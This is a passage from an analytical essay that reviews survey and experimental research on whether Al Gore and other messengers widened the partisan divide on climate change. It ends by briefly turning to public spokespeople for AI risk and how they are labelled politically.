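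The amount of news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their scepticism about climate change. Tesler then looked at evolution, which many conservatives also reject despite a scientific consensus, but which politicians argue about much less. The amount of news they followed made no difference to their views on evolution. A general distrust of science should have produced similar patterns for both subjects, so the difference suggests that conservatives learned their climate scepticism from political debate.

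The pattern was different in the 1990s, before the news media presented climate change as a partisan issue. Conservatives who followed politics were then more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. They were also the conservatives most likely to have heard of *Earth in the Balance* and of the vice president who wrote it. If Gore's support for the cause had been enough to turn conservatives against it, they should have turned against it first. This is further evidence against claim (a), that Gore started the divide.

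Tesler also compared the United States with other countries. The United States was the only country where greater interest in politics went with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Gore's film was widely shown abroad, so its content alone cannot explain the American pattern. The pattern is consistent with a messenger effect, since the United States was the one country where Gore belonged to a party that conservatives opposed. It is equally consistent with Republican leaders opposing climate action and their supporters following them.

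Tesler's evidence on the news cannot separate these two explanations, because Americans who follow politics hear from both parties. His survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical about man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. Their acceptance would be an in-party cue for Republican voters. If enough Republicans joined the Democrats, it would also become a **consensus cue**, a sign that leaders of both parties agree. The experiment suggests that Republican leaders' own position mattered, regardless of any harm Gore did by taking the opposite one.

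## Experiments that change the speaker and keep the message

In an experiment, researchers can separate the effect of Gore's message from the effect of Gore himself by giving everyone the same words and choosing at random which speaker each person hears. Polls and studies of the news cannot do this, because everyone who watched his film heard the lecture from him.

To detect backlash, researchers also need a group that gets no message. Suppose that 40 per cent of Republicans who watch nothing accept that warming has begun, compared with 44 per cent of those who watch Gore and 50 per cent of those who watch a scientist read Gore's script. Gore has done 6 points worse than the scientist, but he has not caused a backlash, because acceptance is still 4 points higher among those who watched him than among those who watched nothing. To find out whether he widened the partisan gap, the researchers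 would need the same three figures for Democrats. Few experiments have all of these groups.

### Gore and a scientist with the same script

The most direct test used a clip of about three and a half minutes from the film, in which Gore describes melting ice in Antarctica and Greenland, then shows how far the sea would flood places such as Florida, Shanghai and Calcutta. Researchers refilmed the lecture with an actor and extras, keeping the same words, graphics, camera angles and costumes. A caption introduced Gore as "politician and former presidential candidate" and the actor as "Howard Matthews, climate scientist from Harvard University". In a third version, Matthews spoke the same words in an interview in his office. In a fourth, an unnamed narrator read them over the graphics.

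The experiment took place in December 2008, and the *Journal of Science Communication* published the results in 2018. Students at two large universities in the American Midwest each watched one version online. After the researchers excluded 73 who had left before the video ended, 274 remained. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to look for more information, to discuss the clip with others and to try to persuade their friends to do things such as take the bus.

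Gore and the scientist did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, whether the scientist gave a lecture or an interview. The only clear difference was between Gore and the unnamed narrator. Gore's viewers rated themselves about 0.8 points more likely to discuss the clip. They also felt worse after watching it, and the researchers linked about a third of the 0.8 points to those feelings.

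This is weak evidence against claim (c), that another speaker with the same message and reach would have widened the partisan gap less. The main weakness is that the researchers did not test Republicans separately. They recorded how liberal or conservative each student was, but used this only to adjust the ratings for persuading friends. If Gore had pleased the liberals and annoyed the conservatives, the two reactions could have cancelled out. The groups were also small, with 74 students watching Gore and 139 watching one of the two scientist versions, so chance alone could produce a difference of about half a point between Gore and either version.

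The researchers didn't ask whether the students believed what they had heard, either. Someone who thought Gore was a fraud might well tell a friend about the clip or look up more about him, and would then score highly. The measure of bad feelings combined distress, anxiety, fear, sadness and anger, so a high score could mean either that the melting ice had frightened the students or that Gore had irritated them.

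The average student was about 12 when Gore ran for president. More than a third had already seen the film, but their ratings were no different from the other students'. The experiment makes it unlikely that Gore put young viewers off much more than a scientist would have, but it is weak evidence of how a 50-year-old Republican who had voted against him would have reacted.

### Democratic cues and strong Republicans

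Alongside their study of polls and newspapers, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in 2019 with 2,970 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. They randomly assigned participants to six conditions, including a Democratic cue, a cue from Republicans on the opposing side and a consensus cue. They measured scepticism about climate change on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked at Republicans separately.

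The Democratic cue raised average scepticism among strong Republicans by 0.06, or 6% of the scale's length. This backlash was small, but it came from the same kind of cue that Merkley and Stecula had linked to Republican scepticism in the polls.

The opposing Republican cue raised scepticism by a similar amount. So the experiment supports both main explanations for the divide, that Republicans reacted against Democrats such as Gore and that they followed their own leaders. It cannot show which mattered more after 2006, because that depends on how many cues of each kind Republicans received.

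The consensus cue did not widen the gap between the parties, even though people who saw it learned that Democrats supported the position. Strong Republicans seem to have reacted against Democrats only when Democrats appeared to be alone. If they had rejected whatever Democrats wanted, the consensus cue should have made them more sceptical too. On this evidence, a well-known Republican who agreed with Gore could have prevented much of the harm without Gore having to step aside.

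A shift of 0.06 is large enough to account for the 3-point fall between 2006 and 2008 in the share of Republicans who told Gallup that warming had begun, but for less than half of the 13-point fall between 2008 and 2010. The comparison is rough, because a scale differs from a yes-or-no question and most Republicans are not strong Republicans. Merkley and Stecula also tested a single cue from Democrats in general, whereas a regular Fox News viewer in 2007 came across Gore repeatedly.

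### When the other party's candidate agrees with yours

The effect of a famous politician's name may differ from that of a party label. In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) tested the effect of Barack Obama's and John McCain's names during the 2008 presidential campaign. He asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which the candidates had taken the same position. He could therefore truthfully tell one group that Obama supported a policy and another that McCain did. A third group read the policy without a name.

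Republicans who read that Obama supported a policy were more likely to oppose it than Republicans who saw no name, and Democrats reacted the same way to McCain. Neither candidate's name increased support in his own party. In *Polarizing Cues* (2014), a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Nicholson added that presidents are likely to face opposition to their proposals simply because of their party.

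The Republicans who saw Obama's name turned against a policy that their own candidate also supported, because nobody had told them that he did. Republicans were in much the same position over climate change in 2007. McCain favoured action, but Fox featured Gore in more than half of its climate stories. Nicholson's result is good evidence that a prominent Democrat can turn Republicans against a policy when they don't hear from their own side, though his experiment was about other issues and gave people only a short description of each policy.

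### Experts with a party label

Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, suspected that the effect of a party label depends on how divided the public already is. In 2012 they put nine foreign policy questions to about 2,000 people in a large national survey. On each question, one group read only background information. The other three also read an expert opinion, which was the same for each group except that the researchers attributed it to Democratic experts, Republican experts or experts with no stated party. Each attribution was true, because the researchers had chosen opinions that some people in both parties held.

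The table shows how these attributions changed the share of Republicans who agreed with the experts on six of the questions. The first column of figures is the partisan gap among people who read only the background.

| Expert opinion | Partisan gap (points) | Experts with no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate over China's currency policy | 5 | +16 | +18 | +20 |
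| Use the World Trade Organization more to settle disputes | 6 | +23 | +23 | +34 |
| Move naval forces towards China | 18 | +9 | −6 | +5 |
| Make the military less dependent on fossil fuels | 26 | +6 | −1 | +3 |
| Join the International Criminal Court | 28 | +27 | +17 | +27 |
| Limit emissions through cap and trade | 40 | 0 | 0 | +11 |

On trade disputes and China's currency, which had hardly divided the parties, Republicans moved a long way towards the experts' view even when the experts were Democrats. On cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit, only Republican experts moved them. The International Criminal Court fits this pattern less well, because the parties were 28 points apart but Democratic experts still persuaded many Republicans. Guisinger and Saunders group it with the less divided issues because most people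 in both parties initially disagreed with the experts or were unsure, which left much room for persuasion.

Democratic experts caused no clear backlash among Republicans over cap and trade, but with fewer than 200 Republicans in each group, the experiment could have missed a fall of several points. Only 18 per cent of Republicans favoured the policy to begin with, so there was also little support to lose. Support clearly fell among Democrats, by 11 points, when they read that Republican economists favoured the policy, even though their own party mostly supported it. The gain among Republicans and the loss among Democrats almost cancelled out in the public as a whole, but together they narrowed the gap between the parties by about 22 points.

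If the same rule applies to belief in warming, Gore's party affiliation should have done little harm before the public divided. By March 2006 the partisan gap over whether the effects of warming had begun was 25 points, similar to the gaps on military fuel and naval forces. On those two questions, Democratic experts failed to persuade Republicans but did not clearly move them in the opposite direction. This suggests that by 2006 Gore was a poor choice for persuading Republicans, which would support claim (c). It does not show that he made them more sceptical. His effect may also have differed from that of the experts in this experiment, who were unnamed and had not been attacked on television for years.

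### A president's words in an actor's voice

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) avoided both limits by using Obama and Donald Trump, two of the best-known and most divisive politicians in the country. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, they played people excerpts from the two presidents' immigration speeches. Each president had given a televised address that included both protections for immigrants and measures against illegal immigration, so the researchers could take a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant excerpt from each. They also hired an actor to record the same four excerpts.

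The experiment had 13,099 participants and ran in October and November 2020, around the presidential election. Some participants heard a president, some heard the actor read "an excerpt of a presidential speech" without learning whose it was, and some heard nothing. Everyone then answered 16 questions about immigrants and immigration policy. With these three groups, the experiment could test for both a messenger effect and backlash in each party, unlike the one with Gore's film.

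People who heard a president moved towards what he said, by about 2 to 8 per cent, in seven of the eight combinations of speech and party. The exception was Trump's pro-immigrant speech, which had no significant effect on Democrats. None of the eight showed a backlash. Obama's pro-immigrant speech made Republicans more favourable to immigrants, although only 17 per cent of the Republicans called themselves his fans. This is the closest comparison in these experiments to Gore speaking to Republicans about the climate, because a famous Democrat was making a Democratic argument in his own voice.

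The opposing party's president was also not significantly less persuasive than the actor reading the same words. A president's identity mattered only when he told his own supporters something that went against their party's usual view. Trump's pro-immigrant speech moved Republicans by 6.9 per cent, and 60 per cent of that effect came from knowing the speaker was Trump. Obama's anti-immigrant speech moved Democrats by 7.6 per cent, with 44 per cent of the effect due to knowing he was the speaker.

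The researchers also tested whether a president's voice alone could provoke a reaction. Two further groups heard Obama or Trump "pardon" a turkey, a White House ceremony held before Thanksgiving. This had no effect on participants' views about immigration.

Afrouzi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how a reasonable listener would respond to learning who is speaking. In simplified notation:

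*change in belief* = (1 − *p*) × (*r* − *q*)

Here *p* is how likely the listener already thought it was that this person was the speaker. *r* is how likely she thinks the claim is to be true if it comes from him, and *q* is the same for a claim from someone else. The first bracket measures her surprise at who the speaker is, and the second measures how much more, or less, she trusts him than the alternatives. If either is zero, learning the speaker's name doesn't change her belief in the claim.

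A hypothetical Republican hears an anonymous recording about melting ice. She would think its claims 40 per cent likely to be true if they came from Gore and 60 per cent likely if they came from anyone else. If she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the words were Gore's, learning that they are his lowers her belief by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. If she thought there was an 80 per cent chance, it lowers her belief by only 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. She distrusts Gore equally in both cases, but in the second she had already lowered her belief in the claims because they sounded like him.

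An anonymous recording is therefore not always neutral, and comparing it with a named speaker can make the messenger effect look too small. This may partly explain why Obama's voice made so little difference to Republicans, who could often have guessed whose pro-immigrant speech the actor was reading. Comparing Gore with a named scientist avoids this problem. But guessing cannot explain the absence of backlash, because people who heard Obama still ended up closer to his position than those who heard nothing.

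Afrouzi and colleagues also found that the gap between the parties on immigration grew by 11 per cent when people heard their own president repeat their party's usual view. The message itself caused the increase, and the president's identity had no significant additional effect. Selective exposure could have widened the gap after Gore's film in a similar way.

### Why some experiments find backlash and others don't

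Researchers disagree about how often people react against the other party, according to *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences* (Sevenans and van Erkel, 2025). The paper reports a survey experiment in Belgium on why people respond negatively to a policy when they learn that a party they dislike supports it and they have no cue from their own. The results pointed to two separate mechanisms. Backlash is therefore not limited to the American two-party system. *Partisan cueing and preferences for fiscal integration in the European Union* (2025) reports an experiment in five countries that used real party positions on joint European debt. Cues from both favoured and opposed parties affected people's preferences.

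One likely reason the results conflict is that the studies gave people different amounts of information along with the cue. Nicholson's participants had only a short description and a name, while those who heard Obama and Trump listened to several paragraphs of argument. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking hard about the policy did not. If this holds for Gore, his party should have mattered least to people who sat through his lecture and most to the much larger group who saw him for a few seconds on the news.

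News stories usually contain more information than experimental materials, and their party cues can be harder to spot. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, therefore collected 70 real news articles about political proposals and tested each with and without its party cues on representative samples of Americans, 12,177 people in all. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, which makes it doubtful that any single news story about Gore turned many Republicans against climate action.

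This evidence does not rule out a larger effect from years of such stories. Experiments usually measure opinions within minutes of one article or speech, and researchers cannot randomly assign some Americans to spend a decade without hearing about Al Gore. Modest effects might add up over time or fade before the next story appears.

Participants' prior knowledge can also hide an effect. If a Republican has known for years that Democrats want action on climate change, reading it once more gives her no new reason to react. Any backlash happened when she first learned it, before the experiment could measure it. This problem is worst for familiar subjects, as climate change was by 2019, so Merkley and Stecula's 0.06 could be smaller than the effect of the same cue in the 1990s. But people disliked the opposing party more by 2019, which could have made the effect larger.

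### Gore or the policies he stood for

The message stays the same in all of these comparisons, but Republicans may have disliked the message itself. Given Gore's record on energy taxes and the Kyoto Protocol, a Republican who saw him on television could have objected to the taxes and regulations likely to follow, regardless of who proposed them.

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They had Republicans and Democrats read about different solutions to climate change, then asked whether they agreed with a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 22 per cent agreed when the solution was government regulation, and 55 per cent when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The solution made no such difference to Democrats.

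Campbell and Kay call this **solution aversion**, people's tendency to deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. The tendency is illogical, because the cost of a carbon tax has no bearing on how fast the world is warming. It is also not limited to Republicans. In another of their experiments, people who favoured gun control took violent break-ins less seriously when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

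Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people's values affect their view of risks, and his colleagues found a related effect in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). They asked people in the United States and England to judge a study of climate change after reading a newspaper article. Some read an article calling for stricter limits on carbon emissions, and others read one calling for research into geoengineering, the deliberate use of technology to alter the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space. Readers with different political and cultural outlooks disagreed more about the study after the article on carbon limits than after the one on geoengineering.

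Both experiments produced the kind of division that Gore's critics blame on him, though neither involved him. The 33-point difference among Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment is much larger than the effect of any speaker or party label on belief in climate change in the experiments above. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different questions and kinds of participants, but it suggests that a climatologist who presented Gore's slides and then called for a carbon tax would have met much of the same resistance.

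However, the remedy and the messenger are hard to separate completely. "Government regulation" is itself something of a party cue, because most Americans know which party favours it more. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study may therefore have reacted partly to the sense that a Democrat was talking. In Guisinger and Saunders' experiment, Republican support for cap and trade rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the experts who recommended it were Republicans, which suggests that dislike of the policy is not the whole explanation.

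A better test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would vary both the speaker and the message. Some Republicans would hear Gore call for a carbon tax and others would hear him call for cheaper nuclear power, while two more groups would hear a scientist make the same two appeals. If Gore did badly only with the tax, the policy would be mainly to blame. If he did worse than the scientist with both appeals, that would strongly support the critics who blame the messenger.

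The evidence so far suggests that the reaction blamed on Gore was partly a reaction to the policies people associated with him, perhaps more than to Gore himself. A Republican or a general calling for the same carbon tax would have avoided only part of that reaction.

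## Republican, religious and paired spokespeople for climate action

Gore tried to deal with the messenger problem himself. Less than two years after his film opened, a group he chaired paid for television advertisements in which well-known opponents sat side by side and agreed about climate change. Nobody seems to have measured their effect on public opinion. In later studies of similar speakers, Republicans usually responded better to someone from their own side than to a Democrat.

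### Gore's unlikely pairs

Gore founded the Alliance for Climate Protection in 2006 and it launched its "We Campaign" around the start of April 2008. The New York Times' *Gore Group Plans Ad Blitz on Global Warming* (2008) reported that the group planned to spend $300 million over three years and recruit 10 million advocates for laws to cut emissions. The group had raised about half of the money, mostly from anonymous donors. Some came from Gore himself, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News. John Murry, a marketing professor, told the *Times* that the media budget should be ten times as large, because Coca-Cola and Pepsi each spent over a billion dollars a year promoting soft drinks.

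Some of the advertisements were meant to show that climate change was not a partisan issue. Grist, an environmental news site, listed three planned pairs: Al Sharpton, a civil rights activist and Democrat, with the conservative television evangelist Pat Robertson; the Dixie Chicks, a country band, with the country singer Toby Keith; and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, with Newt Gingrich, a Republican former Speaker. The advertisement with the Dixie Chicks and Keith seems never to have run.

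Gore telephoned Pelosi and Gingrich in February 2008 to invite them to appear in the ad, according to the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* (2009), which reproduces the script. They sit on a small sofa in front of the Capitol. Gingrich says that "our country must take action to address climate change", and Pelosi asks for cleaner forms of energy. Neither mentions Gore, a tax or a regulation, so the script signaled to Republican viewers that the two parties agreed and contained little they would dislike other than Pelosi's presence.

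The alliance spent $1,139,896 on the television and magazine versions of the Pelosi and Gingrich advertisement. This was 9.6 per cent of its television and print spending in that phase of the campaign, but only 0.4 per cent of the planned $300 million. The television version ran from 17 to 30 April and again on 6 May, a night of Democratic primaries, when the alliance hoped to reach "political junkies" of both parties. A firm that monitors advertising counted about 300 showings, almost all on the three cable news channels, according to a news article attached to Judicial Watch's *Complaint against Rep. Nancy Pelosi and the Alliance for Climate Protection* (2008). That audience was difficult to persuade, since conservatives who follow the news closely are the most sceptical about climate change, as Tesler found.

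Romm credited both the film and the We Campaign with reducing polarisation for a time. But Gallup's March 2008 poll came before the campaign began, and by the next poll liberals and conservatives had moved much further apart. Romm's figures therefore can't show that the campaign worked, though the wider gap doesn't show that it failed, since the recession and Obama's election also came between the two polls.

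The paired advertisements were only a small part of what people heard from Gore's side. Columbia Journalism Review (2008) noted in October that the "couch commercials" had attracted a lot of attention, but that the campaign was by then promoting renewable energy. ABC refused to run one of the renewable energy advertisements because it was too controversial. Gore was also still a partisan. In *Climate Shift* (2011), the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet wrote that Gore combined his climate message with attacks on Republicans, campaigned for Democratic candidates and worked with the progressive group MoveOn.org. A Republican who liked a paired advertisement and then learned who had paid for it had some reason to doubt that the two sides agreed.

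### What it cost to cross party lines

Gingrich's interest in the climate predated 2008. In 1989 he co-sponsored a bill stating that climate change was "resulting from human activities", according to a news report reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011).

The advertisement became a serious problem for Gingrich in 2011, when he ran for the Republican presidential nomination and for a time led the field. ABC News' *Romney Jabs Newt Over 2008 Global Warming Ad* (2011) describes a town hall meeting in South Carolina at which someone asked Mitt Romney about global warming. "First of all, I'm not planning on cutting an ad with Nancy Pelosi," Romney replied, and the crowd applauded. Romney also created a website to mock the advertisement, Mother Jones (2012) reported, and a group supporting another candidate, Rick Perry, attacked Gingrich over it, according to PolitiFact. A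 press release from a fourth candidate, the Bachmann campaign's *"Newt Romney" on Global Warming and Cap-and-Trade* (2011), said that Gore had "convinced Gingrich to sit on a couch" with Pelosi in support of cap and trade, although the advertisement's script mentioned neither Gore nor cap and trade.

Gingrich called the advertisement "the dumbest thing I've done in the last four years" and added, "I can't defend it", according to HuffPost's *Newt Gingrich*. He also changed his position on the science. When the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked him whether man-made warming was real, he said, "I believe we don't know."

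Much of this punishment was for appearing with Pelosi, and Romney's joke about Gingrich didn't depend on any view about the climate. But Michele Bachmann's press release also attacked Romney, who had made no such ad with Pelosi, for accepting the "unproven theory" of man-made warming, so accepting it was a liability too.

The episode may have left Republicans with a cue against climate action that was stronger than the cue in favour that Gore had paid for. Only a few cable viewers saw a famous Republican agree with a Democrat in 2008, but anyone following the primary in 2011 could see him apologise for it while his rivals competed to distance themselves.

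Pelosi took a smaller risk. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, complained that the advertisement was an illegal contribution to her campaign because it had run in her district within 90 days of a primary. The Federal Election Commission's lawyers thought she and the alliance had probably broken the rules, but the commissioners dismissed the case, as Walther, Petersen and colleagues explain in their *Statement of Reasons*. Her side argued that the advertisement had hardly helped her, since it showed her beside "a famous Republican who was an anathema to her Democratic primary voters". This was probably true, although it also suited her defence.

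Other Republicans had reason to be careful about supporting climate action. Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina, called for it and lost his primary in 2010. Tea Party challengers threatened many Republican incumbents that year, so his position on climate change may not have been the only reason he lost.

Crossing party lines may be safer in a large group, because opponents would find it harder to single out one member than someone acting alone. In 2021 John Curtis, a Republican congressman from Utah, launched a Conservative Climate Caucus with more than 50 members. He told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that the word "climate" had turned Republicans off because they associated it with Al Gore and with the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan for climate and jobs. But the caucus set out to educate colleagues and think of ideas, which is a smaller commitment than Inglis's call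 for action.

### Republicans who corrected a Republican

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) tested whether Republican politicians are more persuasive about climate science than Democrats or scientists. They describe the work in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. They recruited 1,338 people online and had them all read an article in which Republican Senator Inhofe rejected the scientific consensus. One group read no correction, while the other three read nearly identical corrections, each attributed to a different source: scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

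The Republican correction worked best on Republicans and independents. It most affected how serious they thought climate change was, and their ratings were up to 15 per cent higher than those of people who had read the scientists' correction. Democrats also agreed with the science more when a Republican corrected Inhofe than when another Democrat did.

An earlier pilot study with 969 people gives a better idea of the size of these effects. On a ten-point scale of belief that climate change exists, Republicans who read only a denial averaged 6.4. The average was 6.5 among those who also read a correction from Democrats, 7.2 with one from the IPCC and 7.6 with one from fellow Republicans. Each group contained only about 50 Republicans, and the corrections were worded differently, a problem that Benegal and Scruggs fixed in the main study.

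The pilot showed no sign of backlash, since Republicans who read the Democrats' correction held almost the same views as those who read the denial alone. But the researchers had no group that read nothing, so the Republicans' correction may only have undone the harm the denial had just caused. They also measured opinions right after the article, so the effect may have been brief.

Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who call climate change serious are persuasive because Republicans rarely say so and doing so can lose them votes. To illustrate how this could work, a hypothetical Republican voter might think there is a 40 per cent chance that warming is serious. She thinks a Democrat has a 95 per cent chance of calling it serious if it is and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't, so hearing one say so should raise her estimate only to 41 per cent. She thinks a Republican has a 20 per cent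 chance of calling it serious if it is and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't, so hearing one say so should raise her estimate to 73 per cent.

On this account, Gore was more uninformative than harmful as a messenger, because Republicans would have expected him to say the same thing whether or not it was true. The account also implies that the punishment Gingrich and Inglis received helps make such statements believable. If Republicans could call for climate action without risk, more of them would do so, but each would be less convincing.

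### Four sources for the same appeal

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested a wider range of speakers. In July 2018 they showed 1,850 people recruited online an appeal for more renewable energy and energy efficiency. One version warned of floods, droughts and wildfires, and the other warned of migration and wars over land and water. They attributed each version to Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, military leaders, climate scientists or no named source. Participants answered seven questions, including whether climate change was a threat, whether they supported laws to promote renewable energy and whether man-made climate change was a hoax.

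The table compares Republicans who read an appeal attributed to each named source with Republicans who read the same appeal with no source named. Each source has 14 comparisons, seven for each version of the appeal. The last two columns show the change in belief that climate change is a hoax, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the appeal | Comparisons in which naming the source helped (of 14) | Hoax belief, security version | Hoax belief, environmental version |
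|---|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders | 12 | −0.51 | −0.16 |
| Military leaders | 11 | −0.61 | +0.54 |
| Climate scientists | 9 | −0.06 | +0.43 |
| Democratic leaders | 7 | −0.29 | +0.60 |

Republican leaders were the most persuasive. When these leaders gave the environmental warning, Republicans rated the threat to the environment half a point higher on a five-point scale, and their agreement that scientists had reached a consensus was 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Military leaders' authority seems to depend on the subject. They helped when they talked about national security, but when they talked about the environment, more of the Republicans' answers leaned towards the view that climate change is a hoax.

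The evidence on Democratic leaders is mixed. They made Republicans more inclined to call climate change a hoax and to think that politics drives the research when they gave the environmental version of the message, but less inclined to think either when they gave the security version. Democratic leaders did worse than the unnamed source on exactly half of the comparisons, as one would expect if their name made no difference.

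None of these individual results is very reliable, partly because a typical group had fewer than 60 Republicans. Bolsen and colleagues also used a lenient standard for significance and applied it to changes in both directions. Even if no source had any effect, about 11 of the 56 comparisons among Republicans would meet that standard by chance, and 14 actually met it. The overall pattern for Republican leaders is more convincing than any single figure, though the seven questions are related and so are not seven separate tests.

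Among Republicans, scientists were little more effective than Democratic leaders, except that their environmental warning increased agreement that a scientific consensus exists. When scientists gave the security warning, participants as a whole became less sure that climate change was happening and less supportive of renewable energy laws. Bolsen and colleagues had expected scientists to strengthen the environmental appeal, but found no support for that in the full sample. These results weaken the case for replacing Gore with a climatologist, at least for an audience in 2018.

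Republican sources had few clear effects on Democrats, who mostly gave answers near the top of the scale whoever was speaking. But in Guisinger and Saunders' experiment, Democrats turned against cap and trade when Republican economists endorsed it. Republican spokespeople may be more likely to alienate Democrats when they recommend a policy than when they describe a danger.

### A month of videos in two districts

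In these experiments, the researchers chose what participants read and made sure they saw it. Goldberg, Gustafson, Rosenthal and Leiserowitz tested Republican and conservative speakers under more realistic conditions, in a field experiment published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly picked zip codes in which to advertise. From 19 July to 20 August 2019, selected people in those areas saw videos on Facebook, YouTube and other websites.

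The speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank; and Inglis, who had lost his seat nine years earlier. Each spoke from personal experience. Keys, for example, said rising seas were affecting at least 19 military bases. People in the chosen areas saw about seven videos on average.

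Afterwards the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas with the videos and half in areas without:

| Percentage who said global warming | Republicans, no videos | Republicans, videos | Democrats, no videos | Democrats, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 |
| Is caused by humans | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 |

Among Republicans shown the videos, 41 per cent thought warming would harm future generations, compared with 25 per cent of those not shown them. If the survey's 540 Republicans were split about evenly between the two groups, chance could produce differences of around 8 points, so the results on human causes and future generations are more reliable than the result on whether warming is real.

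These are large effects for online advertising, but they left the partisan gap almost unchanged. On whether warming is real, the gap was 54 points without the videos and 53 with them. On whether humans cause it, the gap was 57 points without them and 56 with them. The videos were aimed at Republicans, but they shifted Democrats' views on both questions nearly as much. So a speaker can persuade many Republicans without narrowing the gap between the parties.

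The experiment also cannot show how much the speakers mattered. No group saw the same videos with Gore or an unknown actor, and Keys's argument about military bases might have appealed to Republicans whoever made it. The audience was also easier to persuade than the We Campaign's cable viewers. Grist reports that the advertisers used software to find conservatives "in the middle of the spectrum" on climate change and showed them the videos as often as possible. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted or test the videos in heavily Republican districts.

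### The Pope

Pope Francis belonged to no American party and led a socially conservative church with millions of Republican members. In June 2015 he published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (an open letter to the Church) that called action on climate change a moral duty. Some campaigners hoped it would reach conservative Catholics whom Gore could not.

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, compared national surveys from before and after the Pope's encyclical, with extra interviews of Catholics. The surveys included 1,381 interviews before it and 1,374 after, according to ScienceBlog's *Despite papal letter, Catholics and the public politically divided on climate change*. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about the climate overall than people who had not, but they were more divided, with liberals more concerned and conservatives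 less. Conservative Catholics, whose Church and political allies disagreed, tended to see the Pope as less credible on climate change.

A later study by the same research centre similarly found that the encyclical made the Pope more credible on climate change mainly among liberals (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals*, 2017). Conservatives were less likely to find him more credible and so less likely to change their beliefs. The researchers concluded that prominent people "cannot simply leverage their authority" on heavily politicised issues.

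But comparing people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not is a weak test of whether it divided them. People who hear about papal letters tend to follow the news, and Americans who follow the news were already more divided over climate change. Comparing the same people before and after the encyclical is safer. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) did this in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States* and found that the encyclical influenced Catholics both by changing their factual beliefs and by making them see climate change as a moral question.

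These findings are compatible if the Pope persuaded some Catholics but few conservative ones, who found it easier to change their opinion of him than their opinion of climate change. Part of the reason may be that the encyclical stressed the harm climate change does to the poor, and some conservatives may have taken this as an argument for policies they opposed.

### No party, the doubting party or both parties

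The Pope's experience suggests that people see a speaker without a party as neutral only while the parties are not divided on the issue. By 2015 Republicans knew which party wanted climate action, so anyone who called for it sounded like an ally of the Democrats. Similarly, in Guisinger and Saunders' study, nonpartisan experts persuaded Republicans on trade, where the parties hardly differed, but not on cap and trade. A climatologist in Gore's place might therefore have helped most in the 1990s, although it would also have been hardest to attract an audience then.

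A Republican speaker can still persuade people after climate change has divided the parties, because the speech itself is evidence that it is acceptable for a Republican to worry about the climate. It is hard to find one who will keep speaking out. Researchers can invent "a group of Republican leaders" who warn about the climate, but a campaign has to recruit real ones, and their rivals will use those warnings against them. Inglis could appear in the 2019 videos partly because he no longer had a seat to lose.

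Visible agreement between the parties partly protects both speakers and gives Democratic viewers no reason to turn against the proposal. In Merkley and Stecula's experiment, the consensus cue did not widen the partisan gap. But an agreement that depends on one person from each side ends when either withdraws, and cross-party statements on AI face the same danger. No study seems to have compared Gingrich alone with Gingrich beside Pelosi, so it isn't clear whether her presence helped or only gave his rivals their best argument against him.

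The number of Republicans who support climate action may matter more than how famous they are. Bolsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018) in which Republicans were more likely to support a climate proposal when Republican leaders endorsed it, largely because the endorsement led them to think that other Republicans supported it. An advertisement with one former Republican Speaker is weak evidence of such support, and viewers could easily take him for an exception. A stronger advertisement was possible in 2008, when the Republican nominee for president favoured action on climate change. By December 2011, Romney was winning applause for promising not to make a climate advertisement.

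## Who speaks publicly about AI risk and how they are labelled politically

No politician is the public face of AI risk the way Gore was for climate change. The people who warn that advanced AI could cause disasters or escape human control include company heads, scientists, authors, religious leaders, and politicians on the left and right. But President Trump's allies have singled out one of them, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Trump's circle considers Amodei the chief spokesperson for AI safety and sees him as an easy foil, partly because of his politics. Myron Ebell described Gore in similar terms.

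### Scientists, campaigners, politicians and a pope

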